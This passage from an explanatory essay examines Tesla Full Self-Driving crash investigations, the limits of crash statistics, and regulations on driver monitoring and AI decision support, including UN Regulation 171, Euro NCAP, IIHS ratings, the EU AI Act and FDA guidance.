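Tesla's Full Self-Driving is also a Level 2 system, despite its name. NHTSA began investigating how it performs in poor visibility in October 2024, and by March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In each case, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated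 the software, but *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* (CBT News) reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

These failures were silent until it was too late to react. But drivers can often see fog or low sun for themselves, so Tesla could teach them this error boundary. "Take over when you can hardly see the road" is short enough to remember, and drivers can follow it even when the car doesn't detect that its cameras are impaired.

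The visibility case was one of three federal investigations into Full Self-Driving running in March 2026, according to Electrek. Another concerns Tesla's reporting of crashes. The third covers 2.9 million cars and began with reports that they ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that NHTSA had 62 complaints by December 2025, and that many drivers in accidents said the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla says in its defence that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene. These instructions may matter in court, but similar ones did not prevent the crashes on Victor's test track.

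NHTSA raised the visibility case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation that does not mean the agency has found the cars defective. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more fatal crashes from federal filings. Redactions in those filings limit what the public, including other owners, can learn from them.

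### The drives that never reach an investigator

Case files can show how a habit leads to a crash, but not how often the same habit causes no harm. The Mountain View driver had his game open on five commutes in a row, and investigators looked at the first four only because he crashed on the fifth. NHTSA's 135 crashes also leave out drivers who saw a hazard and braked in time, so the finding that 82% braked late or not at all doesn't show how drivers usually respond.

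To work out how dangerous inattention is, researchers also need to know how common it is when nothing goes wrong:

relative risk = odds of inattention in crashes / odds of inattention in ordinary driving

Crash files alone can't show how much inattention raises the risk of a crash, because that also depends on how often drivers are inattentive while using the system. Suppose drivers were inattentive in 80% of crashes. If they are inattentive 30% of the time they use the system, inattention makes a crash about nine times as likely, but if they are inattentive 80% of the time, it makes no difference. Field studies with cameras in cars can measure how often drivers are inattentive, provided the studies cover the same system and similar roads.

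Many crashes go unrecorded. Tesla's cars mostly report crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Most other carmakers rely on customers to report crashes. The number of reports therefore can't be used to rank brands by safety, and NHTSA based its conclusions largely on what happened in each crash.

Case files are still useful to a designer, because one well-documented crash is enough to prove that a car can steer into a barrier without an alert. How often this happens matters when a company has to decide which of several faults to fix first, or whether a fix has worked.

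### Rules for drivers who have not learned

The most direct response to these crashes is to require the car to check that the driver is watching. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires this of cars with partial driving automation in the European Union and other places that apply it. The United States does not apply it. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes and, within seconds, ask an inattentive driver to re-engage. If the driver doesn't respond to escalating warnings, the car must bring itself safely to a stop. If a driver repeatedly fails to engage, the car must lock them out of the system for the rest of the trip.

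Such a check might not have saved the Mountain View driver if it had started only when the car swerved, because he had less than six seconds left. But Autopilot had been on for the previous 19 minutes, and an alert every time he looked at his phone would have made the game hard to play. However, the studies of attention reminders showed that drivers learn what a monitor measures, so regulators should test such a check with people who have used it for weeks.

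Where no rule applies, ratings can put pressure on carmakers. IIHS published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards in March 2024. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor the driver's eyes and hands, escalate its warnings quickly and lock out drivers who ignore them. It must also let the driver share the steering, involve the driver in every lane change, and not operate if the seat belt is undone or automatic emergency braking is off. Of the 14 systems tested, one, from Lexus, was rated acceptable, two were rated marginal and 11 were rated poor, including BlueCruise and both Tesla systems. The ratings are based on design features rather than crash records, so they don't show how many crashes a better system would prevent.

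Euro NCAP tries to stop carmakers from offsetting weak driver monitoring with strong steering assistance. When it began grading assisted driving in 2020, it capped the credit for assistance at the car's score for keeping the driver engaged. The Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for engagement, and received an overall grade of "moderate". The cap addresses the mismatch between assistance and engagement that NHTSA later found. Euro NCAP's 2026 star ratings also reward cars that track the driver's eyes well.

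Monitoring can't protect the drivers in the test-track study who watched the obstacle and still hit it, so the car itself has to brake. The NTSB therefore asked NHTSA to test collision avoidance at high speeds and with common roadside objects as well as vehicles. Restricting where a system works can also protect drivers who don't know its limits. If Autopilot had been disabled on highways with crossing traffic, the two Florida drivers wouldn't have needed to know that it couldn't handle a trailer.

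### Rules that tell drivers what to expect

Regulation 171 also has provisions that can help drivers learn. The car must show whether the system is on and alert the driver when the system reaches a limit it can detect. The carmaker must explain the system's limits and must not mislead customers in its advertising about what the system can do. It must also monitor safety-related events once the cars are on the road and report them to the authorities.

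A rule about limits that a car can detect doesn't help when the car fails without detecting it. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla's engineers thought the car had probably lost its prediction of the lane line for a moment or had followed a stronger line to the left. The car might have been able to warn the driver in the first case, but not in the second, because it would have assigned high confidence to the wrong line. Reports from the road could help with such errors if carmakers shared the findings with drivers, for example by naming the kinds of junction where owners most often have to correct the steering.

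China has put more emphasis on advertising and updates. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to stop exaggerating what driver assistance can do, to inform drivers of its limits, and to file software updates with the authorities before releasing them. Officials can then ask what an update changes, but drivers don't learn this from the filing. A mandatory safety standard, published in draft that September, was due to apply to new models from January 2027.

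### Rules for decision support

The European Union's AI Act deals with decision support more directly. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including some in medicine, lending and the courts. Article 13 requires developers of such systems to give the organisations that use them instructions stating how accurate the system is and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may do worse. This is close to a duty to describe the error boundary. The developer of the X-ray aid, for example, would have to disclose that it does worse on bedside films. But the instructions go to the hospital, which still has to tell the radiologist while she is reading one.

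Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The experiments described earlier suggest that awareness alone changes little, so a developer should test whether users actually reject wrong advice. The feedback the radiologist most lacks is how her patients fared, and neither article requires anyone to tell her.

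These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The two articles largely don't apply to cars because cars have their own approval rules.

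United States federal law gives developers a reason to make their software's advice checkable. It exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, on the condition, among others, that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so don't have to rely mainly on the software. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), revised in January 2026, recommends describing in plain language how the software reaches its advice, what data it was developed on and how well it performed in testing, and pointing out when patient information is missing. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption, so the X-ray aid would remain a regulated device, but a program that suggests drug doses might qualify.

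According to the guidance, doctors don't have time to review the basis for advice in an emergency. In routine decisions, people often don't check advice even when they can, as in the meal experiment. A hospital that buys exempt software should therefore record how often doctors open the reasons for its advice, and have doctors use it on old cases where the advice was wrong to see whether they notice.
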